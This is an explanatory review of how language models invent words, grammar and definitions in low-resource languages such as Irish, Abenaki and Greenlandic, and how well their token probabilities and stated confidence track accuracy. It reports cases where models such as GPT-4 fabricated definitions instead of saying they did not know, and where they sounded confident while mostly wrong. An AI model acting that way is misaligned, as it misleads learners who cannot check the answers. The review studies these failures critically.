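GPT-4 almost always picked three sentences anyway. Out of 2,500 prompts, it replied only a handful of times that none of the sentences matched. In one of those replies, it still made up a definition for the nonexistent construction by listing the required features it said the sentences lacked. Dunn and Eida call that definition partly nonsensical.

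They also report that GPT-4 sorted the sentences with 90 to 95% consistency, regardless of the name and the example. They conclude that the model distinguishes constructions that people do not. In the passive set, it tended to separate a sentence about cyclones "driven by" warm water from one about pressure for change "driven by" women's wishes, although both are plain passives.

That percentage may overstate consistency. For each name and sentence type, there were 100 prompts with six sentences each, which makes 1,500 pairings, while a set of 100 sentences has 4,950 possible pairs. Most pairs that appeared together at all would therefore have done so only once, and a pair that appears only once cannot be inconsistent. If the calculation included such pairs, random sorting would also have scored high. The near absence of objections does not depend on this calculation.

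The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the difference between the two English studies. Vitevitch asked for definitions and left ChatGPT free to say that it did not know a word. Dunn and Eida stated that a construction existed and that three sentences showed it, and asked for a reply containing only those three. A learner who writes "Explain the dual in this language" instead of "Does this language have a dual?" similarly assumes that the dual exists, which the learner may have no grounds to believe.

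### Books and an encyclopedia

Some language invented by chatbots has appeared in published books. In December 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine, the *Montreal Gazette* reported that Amazon was selling AI-generated books for learning Abenaki, an Indigenous language of Quebec and New England. The books contained wrong translations and words that were not Abenaki. Members of the Abenaki First Nation found them demeaning to would-be learners, and the books could frustrate those learners' efforts to revive the language.

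In a similar case, Amazon withdrew a Plains Cree language book after APTN News, a broadcaster that covers Indigenous affairs in Canada, contacted the company. APTN's article, *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, connects the book with the spread of AI-generated titles on self-publishing sites, although the headline calls it only "questionable". David Gerhard, head of computer science at the University of Manitoba, told APTN that generative tools with little information on a subject sometimes make up an answer when they should say they don't know.

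A book can mislead a learner more easily than a chatbot can. It includes words like "probably" only if someone added them, and the buyer cannot ask a follow-up question. It also looks like the independent source that a careful learner would use to check a chatbot's answer. A mistake in it stays in print until someone who can judge the language notices it and gets the seller to act.

Wikipedia relies on volunteers to check its articles, and the Greenlandic edition had too few of them. In September 2025, the Wikimedia committee responsible for language editions accepted a proposal to close it, for reasons given in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025). Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed over two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-generated text, which came at first from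 experimental translation programs and more recently from tools such as Google Translate, was often nonsense. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to keep finding and deleting it. The committee ordered the remaining content moved to the Incubator, a site for trial editions.

The problem there began with older translation software, in an edition that already had hardly any contributors, and chatbots were not the main cause. But the case shows how easily a small language's encyclopedia can fill with bad text. Thousands of readers could spot a nonsense article in a large edition, while in Greenlandic the work fell to one person. Greenlandic is also far better placed than Abenaki, because it has a government that uses it and tens of thousands of people who could have corrected the articles if they had taken an interest.

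These reports establish that faulty material reached the public, that it offended speakers of Abenaki and that a competent volunteer spent time deleting it, but not how it affected anyone's knowledge of a language. No figures show how many people studied from the Abenaki books or learned wrong forms from them. The committee wrote of a "risk of harm" to Greenlandic, not of harm already done. Its concern is reasonable, since the statistics students in Li and colleagues' experiment did worse after a chatbot gave them false facts, but that experiment was not about language.

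### How a published error could return in a later model

Developers train language models on text largely from the web. If that text includes a faulty course book or a machine-translated article, a later model can learn the errors as part of the language. Alper and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to take invented word parts seriously in endangered languages, where uncaught mistakes may spread.

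Small languages are more exposed to invented forms because they have so little text. Suppose the correct form of a verb occurs 10 times in all the text a developer can collect, while an invented form occurs 40 times in a self-published book and some web pages based on it. In the simplest case, a model's probabilities will follow these counts, with about 80% for the invented form and 20% for the correct one. In Spanish, the same 40 errors would make almost no difference for a common verb, because the correct form would occur many thousands of times.

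The change in confidence is worse than the error itself. A model that has seen a verb only a few times may spread its probability over several candidate forms, a possible sign that it is guessing. Once the invented form dominates the training text, the spread narrows. The model then has high token-level confidence in a wrong answer because its probabilities match the text it learned from, even though they no longer match what speakers say.

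Real training is more complicated. Developers remove duplicates and filter out pages that look like junk, and a model may infer the correct form from the patterns of other verbs. But developers need good Greenlandic text to train a filter for bad Greenlandic, and many languages have hardly any good text. A speaker of the language could sort the pages by hand, as the Greenlandic administrator did.

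A chatbot with access to web search may also find a faulty page and repeat it without any new training. A learner who compares two chatbots, or a chatbot and a book, may find that they agree because both drew on the same page. Agreement between sources is good evidence only if their errors are independent.

Arčon and colleagues found that the size of a language's Wikipedia best predicts a model's accuracy. This is a correlation, and a large Wikipedia usually goes along with plenty of other writing in and about the language. But if machine translation fills an edition, the number of articles rises while the amount of reliable text stays the same. A developer who used article counts to decide where to trust a model would then trust it in the wrong languages.

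The loop is still a prediction based on how models learn. The accounts of the Abenaki and Cree books and of Greenlandic Wikipedia document errors in published text, but none traces a particular error into a later model's answers. A researcher could test this by listing invented words from a faulty book, asking models trained before and after its publication for the same words, and checking whether the later models produce the inventions with more confidence.

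The effect on a language if people adopted a model's inventions is harder to predict. Castilho and colleagues raise this question about Irish but don't answer it. They point out that many of the invented words resemble what human learners produce, such as English nouns with Irish endings. Irish has also long borrowed words from English. A 1959 dictionary translated "zoo" as *gairdín ainmhithe* ("garden of animals"), while a 1977 dictionary gave *zú*. Some scholars think such replacements damage the language. Others would accept imperfect Irish as a step towards fluency.

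Three of the terms GPT-4 invented were for concepts that had no official Irish term. One was *fótamhicreagraf* for "photomicrograph". The word combines its parts correctly, and a committee of experts might well have chosen it. If Irish speakers adopted it, it would become an ordinary Irish word. But a learner who meets it in a translation today cannot tell that a model made it up, or that the next speaker they talk to may never have heard it.

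## Do token probabilities reveal what a model does not know when data are sparse?

Token probabilities reveal some of what a model does not know. A model's wrong answers usually have lower probabilities than its right ones, but the difference tends to be smaller in languages with less text. The further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot can also raise the probabilities of its answers without making them much more accurate. Almost all the evidence comes from languages with millions of speakers, so applying it to a language like Gitksan is an extrapolation.

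### From token probabilities to a score

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. Software reads the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and divides each by their sum so that they add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 become 60%, 20%, 12% and 8%, so the answer is A with 60% confidence. This score depends on which options the question offers, and the percentages add up to 100 even if all four options are wrong.

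A learner who asks for a verb form gives no options to compare, so the score has to come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The usual correction for length, taking the nth root of the product of n token probabilities, can make the score too high for rare words. A model's vocabulary consists of pieces of text that are frequent in its training data, so a common English word is often a single token, while a word in a small language may take five or six. After the first piece or two, the rest can be easy to predict because few words the model has seen start that way, and these easy predictions raise the score.

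Suppose a model gives a one-token English word a probability of 0.07. It also produces a five-token word in a small language, giving the first token a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four 0.9. The whole word has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁴, which is also about 0.07. But its length-corrected score is the fifth root of that, 0.58, compared with 0.07 for the English word, because averaging in the four likely tokens hides the model's uncertainty about the first.

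*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) shows the effect of the correction across 23 languages. It calculated the negative logarithm of each response's probability, a value that is larger for less expected text. The total for a response varied by a factor of 2.6 between languages, but the average per token was nearly the same in all of them. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the model was about equally sure in every language.

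Different wordings split an answer's probability in the same way as competing spellings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence when asked for the capital of France. Each wording can have a low probability even if the model would almost never name another city.

### Agreement among repeated answers

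Sampling avoids the problem of wording. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers give the same verb form, the confidence is 70%, even if they phrase it differently.

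Answers have to be grouped by meaning, and Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to do this for trivia questions. In a small language, the second model would have to distinguish a spelling variant from a different tense, and it may be no better at the language than the first.

A bigger weakness is that agreement exposes only errors that vary. If a model gives the same wrong form 50 times out of 50, its confidence is 100%. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and found that all four types of detection method it tested detected them poorly. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but as many self-consistent errors or more. If a small model makes 30 varying and 10 consistent errors in 100 answers, and a larger one makes 10 of each, sampling can expose three quarters of the small model's errors but only half of the larger one's.

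Models probably tend to make consistent errors in small languages. The invented Irish verb *shraitheamar* was formed from a real noun by regular rules, and a model that applies the same rules each time will produce the same word. If one faulty book made a wrong form dominate the little text available, a model would also repeat that form.

*Too Consistent to Detect* proposes adding evidence from the internal state of a second model, since the errors a model makes consistently often differ from those of other models. This helped with three model families, but it should help less if both models learned from the same faulty book. Asking a second model to grade the answer may not be safe, because *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found that models used as graders gave systematically higher marks in lower-resource languages.

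### When predicting text is enough for calibration

Researchers already knew that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are often calibrated on individual tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of when these models are also calibrated over meanings.

It starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For each piece of text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Suppose that on some group of questions, a model gives its favourite answer 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Moving ten percentage points to the other answers would lower its average loss on those questions:

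$$(-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3)-(-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4)\approx 0.696-0.673=0.023$$

Training should find an improvement this simple, and once it does, the model's confidence matches its accuracy. But the improvement is simple only if the model can estimate, before it produces the first token, how likely it is to give each answer. This is plausible when the question asks for the capital of France, but less so when it requires a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues proved some steps of this argument and supported the others with partial proofs and experiments.

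The more than 650 experiments covered trivia, hard factual questions and maths. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones. When base models reasoned step by step about school maths problems, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others.

The argument for expecting a base model to be calibrated on short answers, such as verb forms, also assumes that similar questions make up a reasonable share of the training text. If text about a language is a millionth of the total, correcting the overconfidence above lowers the overall loss by only a millionth of 0.023, so training pushes only very weakly toward the correction. A model could still be calibrated there if it carried over what it learned from languages with more text. The experiments don't show whether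 this happens, because their question sets were in English.

### How later training changes confidence

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it on example instructions and responses (instruction tuning), and often by training it further on which answers people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The base version and the version with only instruction tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had preference training was not. Preference training rewards preferred answers instead of accurate prediction of text, so the argument about loss no longer applies.

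Instruction tuning alone can also do harm. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on data from well-resourced languages and tested them on two sets of exam questions, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. The table shows results from the second set for Gemma 2, a small Google model, after tuning on the OpenHermes dataset. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the four options, from 0 (all on one option) to 2 (equal on all four).

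| Language | Training | Accuracy | Entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Base model | 30.1% | 1.82 | 6.9% |
| Bengali | Tuned | 33.2% | 0.94 | 37.3% |
| Bengali | Tuned with label smoothing | 33.3% | 1.78 | 4.6% |
| Amharic | Base model | 26.8% | 1.89 | 7.1% |
| Amharic | Tuned | 28.1% | 1.47 | 18.7% |
| Amharic | Tuned with label smoothing | 28.6% | 1.88 | 8.3% |
| English | Base model | 46.1% | 1.55 | 3.2% |
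| English | Tuned | 52.9% | 0.54 | 31.1% |
| English | Tuned with label smoothing | 52.3% | 1.31 | 4.5% |

In Bengali, tuning raised accuracy by three points and calibration error by thirty. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, Huang and colleagues found that confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Answers in English also became badly overconfident, so sparse data are not the only cause, but accuracy in English rose by almost seven points.

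The harm depended on the model and the tuning data. Tuning Mistral-7B on OpenHermes raised its average ECE over the 42 languages only from 4.1% to 5.3%, which fits Nakkiran and colleagues' result for the same base model. Tuning it on another dataset, Alpaca, raised the average to 19.2%.

Label smoothing helps because it sets the target probability for the correct token below 100%. Ordinary tuning aims for 100% on the correct token and 0% on every other. The model calculates probabilities from raw scores, and no finite gap between scores produces exactly 100%, so training keeps widening the gaps. The wider gaps carry over to languages absent from the tuning data. Huang and colleagues suggest that tuning may make the model's internal representations less varied, but they did not test this explanation.

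With label smoothing at rate β and K possible tokens, the target for the correct token is 1 − β + β/K, and the target for each other token is β/K. If β is 0.1 and there are only four tokens, the targets are 92.5% and 2.5%. The model reaches them when the correct token's raw score is ln(0.925/0.025), or about 3.6, above each of the others, and widening the gap further increases the loss. In practice K is the vocabulary size, but widening the gap past some point still increases the loss.

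Label smoothing does not teach the model any Amharic. With smoothing, Gemma's probabilities for Amharic were spread almost evenly over the four options, and it got 29% of the questions right. Its low confidence was appropriate but would have been little help in picking out the right answers. Smoothing also sometimes increased the calibration error. When Huang and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B on Alpaca, a smoothing rate of 0.1 raised its ECE in Amharic from 14% to 20%, and 0.2 raised it to 32%.

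Examples in the target language can also improve calibration. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, improved calibration outside English by adding a small set of machine-translated examples. For many small languages, however, no translation system is good enough to produce them.

### Calibration in larger and smaller languages

Zhou and colleagues compared eight model families, covering more than 100 languages in all. The figures in the table come from their exam questions in 15 languages. Aya, one of the models shown, was designed for multilingual use, while Llama 3's later training focused mainly on English.

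| Model | Languages | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | English | 61.2% | 4.6% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 | High-resource, including English | 46.6% | 21.7% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 | Low-resource | 36.3% | 23.0% | 0.61 |
| Aya | English | 57.4% | 20.7% | 0.75 |
| Aya | High-resource, including English | 51.7% | 24.3% | 0.71 |
| Aya | Low-resource | 38.0% | 29.6% | 0.65 |

The low-resource languages here are Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba. Each has tens of millions of speakers, yet confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in these languages than in the high-resource group. On the reading test in 122 languages, Llama 3's AUROC also tended to be higher for languages with more web pages (rank correlation 0.66).

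Llama 3 tended to be underconfident outside English, while Aya was overconfident in every language. Overconfidence is worse for a learner who cannot check the answers, although underconfidence may lead the learner to discard correct forms.

Llama 3's ECE figures may be unreliable. Its accuracy in Chinese was 23%, below chance, which suggests a technical problem. The reported ECE of 42% also fits poorly with a Brier score of 0.20. An average gap of 42 points between confidence and accuracy would alone add at least 0.18 to the Brier score, and confidence that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.51) should add about as much again.

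Training on more languages seems to correct a model's level of confidence more easily than it improves how well that confidence picks out errors. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 29 languages and its successor, Qwen3, on 119. English had an ECE 5.5 points lower than the other languages' average in Qwen2.5, but only 1.6 points lower in Qwen3. English's advantage in AUROC hardly changed, at 0.08 in Qwen2.5 and 0.09 in Qwen3, although AUROC outside English rose from 0.70 to 0.73 between the two models.

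The calibration gap between English and other languages also appears when a model writes its own answers. On open-ended factual questions, the expected calibration error of Llama 3's length-corrected probabilities was 13.5% in English and averaged 33.9% in other languages.

Newer models do better, but when their accuracy falls, their confidence still falls by less. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 recent open models in 14 languages. Developers had tuned these models to choose among options and report a probability for each. Outside English, average accuracy fell by 3.5 points and confidence by only 1.8. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3.

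Suppose a developer lets such a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, set so that 95% of its English answers are right. Du and colleagues found that at the same threshold, 90% of the Tamil answers were right, so the share of wrong answers doubled. AUROC on the same questions was also lower in Tamil (0.85) than in English (0.90). With the threshold raised until 95% of the Tamil answers were right, the model answered 60% of the questions, compared with 85% in English.

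Setting a separate threshold for each language requires questions in that language with known answers. With 50 such questions per language, average accuracy on new questions was 93.7%, and with 500 it was 94.9%. A competent speaker could check 50 answers in a small language fairly quickly, but the AUROC for that language may be so low that no threshold keeps many answers while ensuring they are accurate enough.

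In all 23 comparisons that Du and colleagues made, models scored higher on test questions translated by a language model than on human translations of the same questions. Machine translation might be the only affordable way to build a test for a small language, but such a test could make a model look safer than it is.

How well token probabilities reveal errors also depends on the kind of question. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether low confidence in a small model identifies the errors that a larger one would correct. They measured confidence by the gap in probability between the top two options, using questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The AUROC was 0.71 for identifying a text's topic, 0.61 for reading comprehension and 0.51, about chance, for knowledge and reasoning. The small models had under two billion parameters and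 got at most 21% of the knowledge questions right, so a current chatbot may do better. Still, asking for an unfamiliar word is more like a knowledge question than a reading exercise, where the passage contains the answer.

### Signals from inside the model

Llama 3 processes text in 32 layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. Normally, software converts only the last layer's numbers into probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied the same conversion to earlier layers and recorded the probability each gave to the model's final answer. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers earlier. They think the last layers may specialize in producing English, which would make calibration worse in other languages.

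They then calculated confidence by averaging the layers that were better calibrated than the last one, choosing them separately for each language. On new exam questions, this cut Llama 3's ECE from 22% to 6% and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73, without changing any answers. Aya's ECE fell from 24% to 11%, but its AUROC stayed at 0.68.

Choosing layers for each language requires an answer key in that language. Using one set of layers for all languages gave Llama 3 an ECE of 12% and an AUROC of 0.74, so a key for every language may not be necessary. But Zhou and colleagues chose and tested these layers on the same languages, so the layers might not work for a new one.

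In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to estimate the probability that the model's answer is right. They trained it on French questions and answers, then applied it to five other languages without further training. The table compares the probe with length-corrected token probabilities for Qwen3 8B on open-ended factual questions.

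| Language | Probe: AUROC | Probe: ECE | Token probabilities: AUROC | Token probabilities: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 20% | 0.81 | 61% |
| Russian | 0.80 | 16% | 0.79 | 62% |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 16% | 0.81 | 56% |

The token probabilities ranked the answers well in all three languages, but their values were far too high. In Japanese, the model got only 12% of the questions right, yet an ECE of 56% implies an average confidence of nearly 70%. Rescaling these values requires an answer key, so a developer who has one would have to do it for the learner.

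The French probe gave more realistic numbers but ranked Japanese answers poorly. A probe trained on Japanese reached an AUROC of 0.87, so the French probe missed much of the available information. Kyriakou and colleagues expect further losses in languages less closely related to the training language or with less text, but they tested none of the lowest-resource languages.

They also asked the model whether each of its answers was true and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. In Spanish, this measure had an ECE of only 19%, but its AUROC was 0.30, worse than chance. The model rated nearly every answer as false, and most of the answers were false.

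### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Most small languages have no test with known answers. Galyukshev and Alimova (*Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, 2026) tried to estimate a model's accuracy in a language without such a test. They studied 11 models on English, Russian and eight Turkic languages, four of them in two scripts. They expected a model's entropy to vary more from question to question in a language it handles badly, and it did (the correlation between this variation and accuracy was −0.54).

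A formula combining this variation with the model's scores in English and Russian and the number of pieces it needed for each word explained 75% of the differences in accuracy in a language left out of the formula's development. Each model's average accuracy in the other languages explained 44%. But token probabilities contributed little to the improvement. Without the entropy measure, the formula still explained 73%, because most of its success came from the other two measures. Drawing ten answers per question and measuring their agreement added nothing.

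The formula tended to overestimate accuracy in the languages with the fewest resources, where a mistaken estimate would do the most harm. It also gives one figure for a whole language, so a developer could use it to decide whether to offer Karakalpak lessons, but not to identify which verb forms are wrong.

### Questions about a language

None of the multilingual figures above isolates questions about a language's own words and grammar. The Turkic tests include questions on language and literature, but the accuracy figures also cover subjects such as history and physics. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) comes closer, because its models classified sentences in several languages as simple or complex. Confidence based on output probabilities became less reliable in low-resource languages and on unfamiliar kinds of text. Repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched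 off gave more dependable results. The task didn't require a model to produce a word or explain a rule, though. The small inflection models tested on Zarma did produce words, but they were not chatbots.

Learners who ask their questions in English may have an advantage. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, compared nine ways of measuring uncertainty on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages. When models reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the measures worked about as well as they did for high-resource languages. They conclude that models understand low-resource languages better than they write them. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) found that English prompts often improved the accuracy and calibration of Qwen models in low-resource languages, but that translating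 more of a prompt could turn right answers into wrong ones. Reasoning in English also cannot supply an irregular stem that the model has never seen.

### Scores that learners rarely see

Learners normally see only the text of an answer, and developers of commercial models often withhold token probabilities even from researchers. Outsiders can use methods that read a model's internal layers only if the developer publishes the model. Alfarano and colleagues found that in larger models, the confidence a model states, which a learner can ask for, outperforms scores based on probabilities.

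A learner can also imitate sampling by asking the same question in several new chats and comparing the answers. If ten chats give four different verb forms, the learner has good reason to distrust them all. If all ten give the same form, it may be correct or an error the model makes every time.

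## Does the confidence a model states match its accuracy?

A model's stated confidence often does not match its accuracy, though the size of the mismatch varies a great deal between models and subjects. On English multiple-choice questions, the best models tested in 2026 gave fairly accurate percentages for their confidence. On obscure local facts, which may be the closest thing tested to a rare verb form, two strong models from the same year gave percentages that barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

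### How to ask a model for its confidence

The most direct way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for a percentage along with the answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues told each model that 100 meant complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. Other researchers ask for a label such as "fairly certain", or for a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, as in a prompt from *LoVeC* (2025). Scoring each sentence would suit a language lesson, where a chatbot may give the right verb and then explain its ending incorrectly.

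In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked models for the percentage chance that their answer was correct, once before they tried the question and once after showing them their answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on maths questions, the earlier percentages were no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), while the later ones were quite good (0.79). On trivia the gain was small, from 0.66 to 0.70, and on logic puzzles the later percentages were worse than the earlier ones. Recalling a word is more like trivia than like maths, so seeing its own answer probably doesn't help a model much in judging whether the word is right.

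A simpler follow-up question allows only "True" or "False" as a reply. Kyriakou and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to that word, but a learner sees only the word.

### What a stated percentage is based on

A stated percentage is generated text and need not match the token probabilities, but it is not arbitrary. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced how Google's open model Gemma 3 produces it. The model appears to evaluate its answer at the line break after the answer, store the result, and use it later when it writes its confidence. When the researchers replaced the model's internal numbers at that line break with numbers from a question it had answered with low confidence, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The stored evaluation also explained differences in stated confidence that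 token probabilities could not.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a model's stated confidence and its probability-based confidence as partly independent readings of one internal representation, each capturing only part of it. Even that representation was only modestly good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59.

The confidence that small models state is a very poor guide to their accuracy. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities is a much better way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

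### Confident wording in six languages

An early study, *Confidently Wrong* (Krause, Tufa and colleagues, 2023), examined how confident GPT-3.5 sounds when it isn't asked how sure it is. The researchers gave it 1,000 trivia questions in each of six languages, and native speakers judged whether each answer was right and whether its wording was confident.

In English, 83% of the answers were right and 99% sounded confident. In Hindi, about 13% were right and all of them sounded confident. In Amharic, fewer than 1% were right and 28% sounded confident, while the rest were unintelligible. A beginner in Amharic could not dismiss an unintelligible answer at once, as a speaker of the language would.

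The token probabilities were a better guide to errors than the wording. In every language except Hindi, text to which the model assigned lower probability was somewhat more likely to be wrong, but the wording rarely reflected this.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models* (2025) found that models newer than GPT-3.5 still often expressed certainty in wrong answers in all five languages it covered. The models expressed uncertainty most often in Japanese and certainty most often in German and Mandarin, in line with known differences between the languages. A chatbot may therefore sound more certain to some learners than to others because of the language they are taught in.

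### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions, written for the purpose and kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Fifty questions concerned physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty were calculations, and fifty asked for a particular word from a well-known text. The last fifty were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

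Each model answered every question three times. If a model refused, the researchers scored the refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 8.6% |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 5.3% |
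| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 19.8% |
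| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 34.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score to three decimal places, and Claude's lead is smaller than the variation in either model's score between runs. But Gemini's accuracy was almost seven percentage points higher, which by itself improves a Brier score. If each model had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and Claude 0.182. The confidence Claude actually stated lowered its score by 0.079 from that baseline, compared with 0.040 for Gemini, so Claude made better use of its percentages. The gap in how well models used their percentages was wider between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, which were about equally accurate but had Brier scores of 0.213 and 0.133.

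Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the baseline for guessing at random and stating chance-level confidence (lower is better). One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, still had some ability to tell its better answers from its worse ones, since it scored 0.191 but would have scored 0.220 by stating its overall accuracy of 67% every time. But Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by always stating their overall accuracy.

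Flash-Lite nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or 80% to 100%. It was much worse calibrated than the Gemini 2.5 models, although it was newer. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, which matters to learners who use a free or cheap chatbot. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point, with the Low setting scoring worse than Standard or High.

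The word questions most resemble vocabulary questions, because a model has either memorized the word or must guess among plausible options. Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on them. Some OpenAI and Google models often refused to answer them, mostly on copyright grounds, so their results are weaker evidence of whether their confidence matched what they had memorized.

On the unanswerable questions, models tended to state 25% confidence, although they guessed right more often than that. Models can evidently express low confidence when a question makes it obvious that they couldn't know the answer. A question about an Abenaki plural doesn't make this obvious, because it looks like thousands of grammar questions whose answers are in the training data.

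### Confidence in each word of a translation

A learner who gets a whole sentence from a chatbot needs to know which words to doubt. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested whether models can identify those words. They used translations by two open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. Human annotators had already marked the errors.

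The researchers asked the model for its confidence in a translation in five ways. In one, the model listed the parts it was unsure about. In the other four, it rated each word or each token, using either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The researchers did not tell the model that the translation was its own, in case that biased its judgment.

The table compares these methods with the probability of each token and with the entropy of the model's probabilities at that token. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the method flags, and a perfect score is 1. Each cell gives the average for Aya, then for Llama.

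| Method | F1 | ECE | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.04 / 0.06 | | |
| Token probability | 0.12 / 0.12 | 15% / 10% | |
| Entropy | 0.13 / 0.13 | 6% / 5% | |
| List of doubtful parts | 0.12 / 0.14 | 31% / 33% | 0.04 / 0.11 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 / 0.16 | 26% / 24% | 0.13 / 0.16 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 / 0.17 | 12% / 9% | 0.05 / 0.12 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 / 0.14 | 48% / 23% | −0.07 / 0.08 |
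| Label for each token | 0.12 / 0.11 | 25% / 9% | −0.03 / −0.04 |

Every method detected errors better than chance, but none detected them well. Labelling each word worked best for Llama and worst for Aya, so the best way to ask depends on the model. Labels were better calibrated than numbers for both models. Both models used only multiples of 0.1, so their numbers were less precise than they looked.

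Entropy's low ECE is only weak evidence of good calibration. The score for random flags implies that only about 5% of the tokens were wrong, so a model with 100% confidence in every token would also have had an ECE of about 5%. In a small language, where far more of the words would be wrong, a model with the same confidence would be badly miscalibrated.

Stated confidence was about as good at finding errors as token probability or entropy, but had little or no correlation with either. One reason may be that good synonyms split a model's probability, as competing spellings do, even if the model would rate each of them as correct. Combining two signals that are similarly accurate but seldom agree might work better than using either alone. Marashian and colleagues call for tests in lower-resource languages in which people mark the errors, since automatic labels are unreliable.

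### What "I think" is worth

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, and a model could in principle use its own consistent scale, with "perhaps" always standing for the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such a scale in 13 models. They asked each model to hedge when it was unsure, then sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted each sentence. For a phrase such as "I think", they averaged the results over all sentences containing it to measure the model's internal confidence when it used that phrase.

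Within one set of questions, this average predicted the model's internal confidence in new sentences fairly well. It was less accurate on other kinds of questions, where the average error for GPT-5 rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A learner who has worked out how much confidence a chatbot's "probably" conveys in history lessons therefore cannot assume that it conveys the same confidence about Ojibwe verbs.

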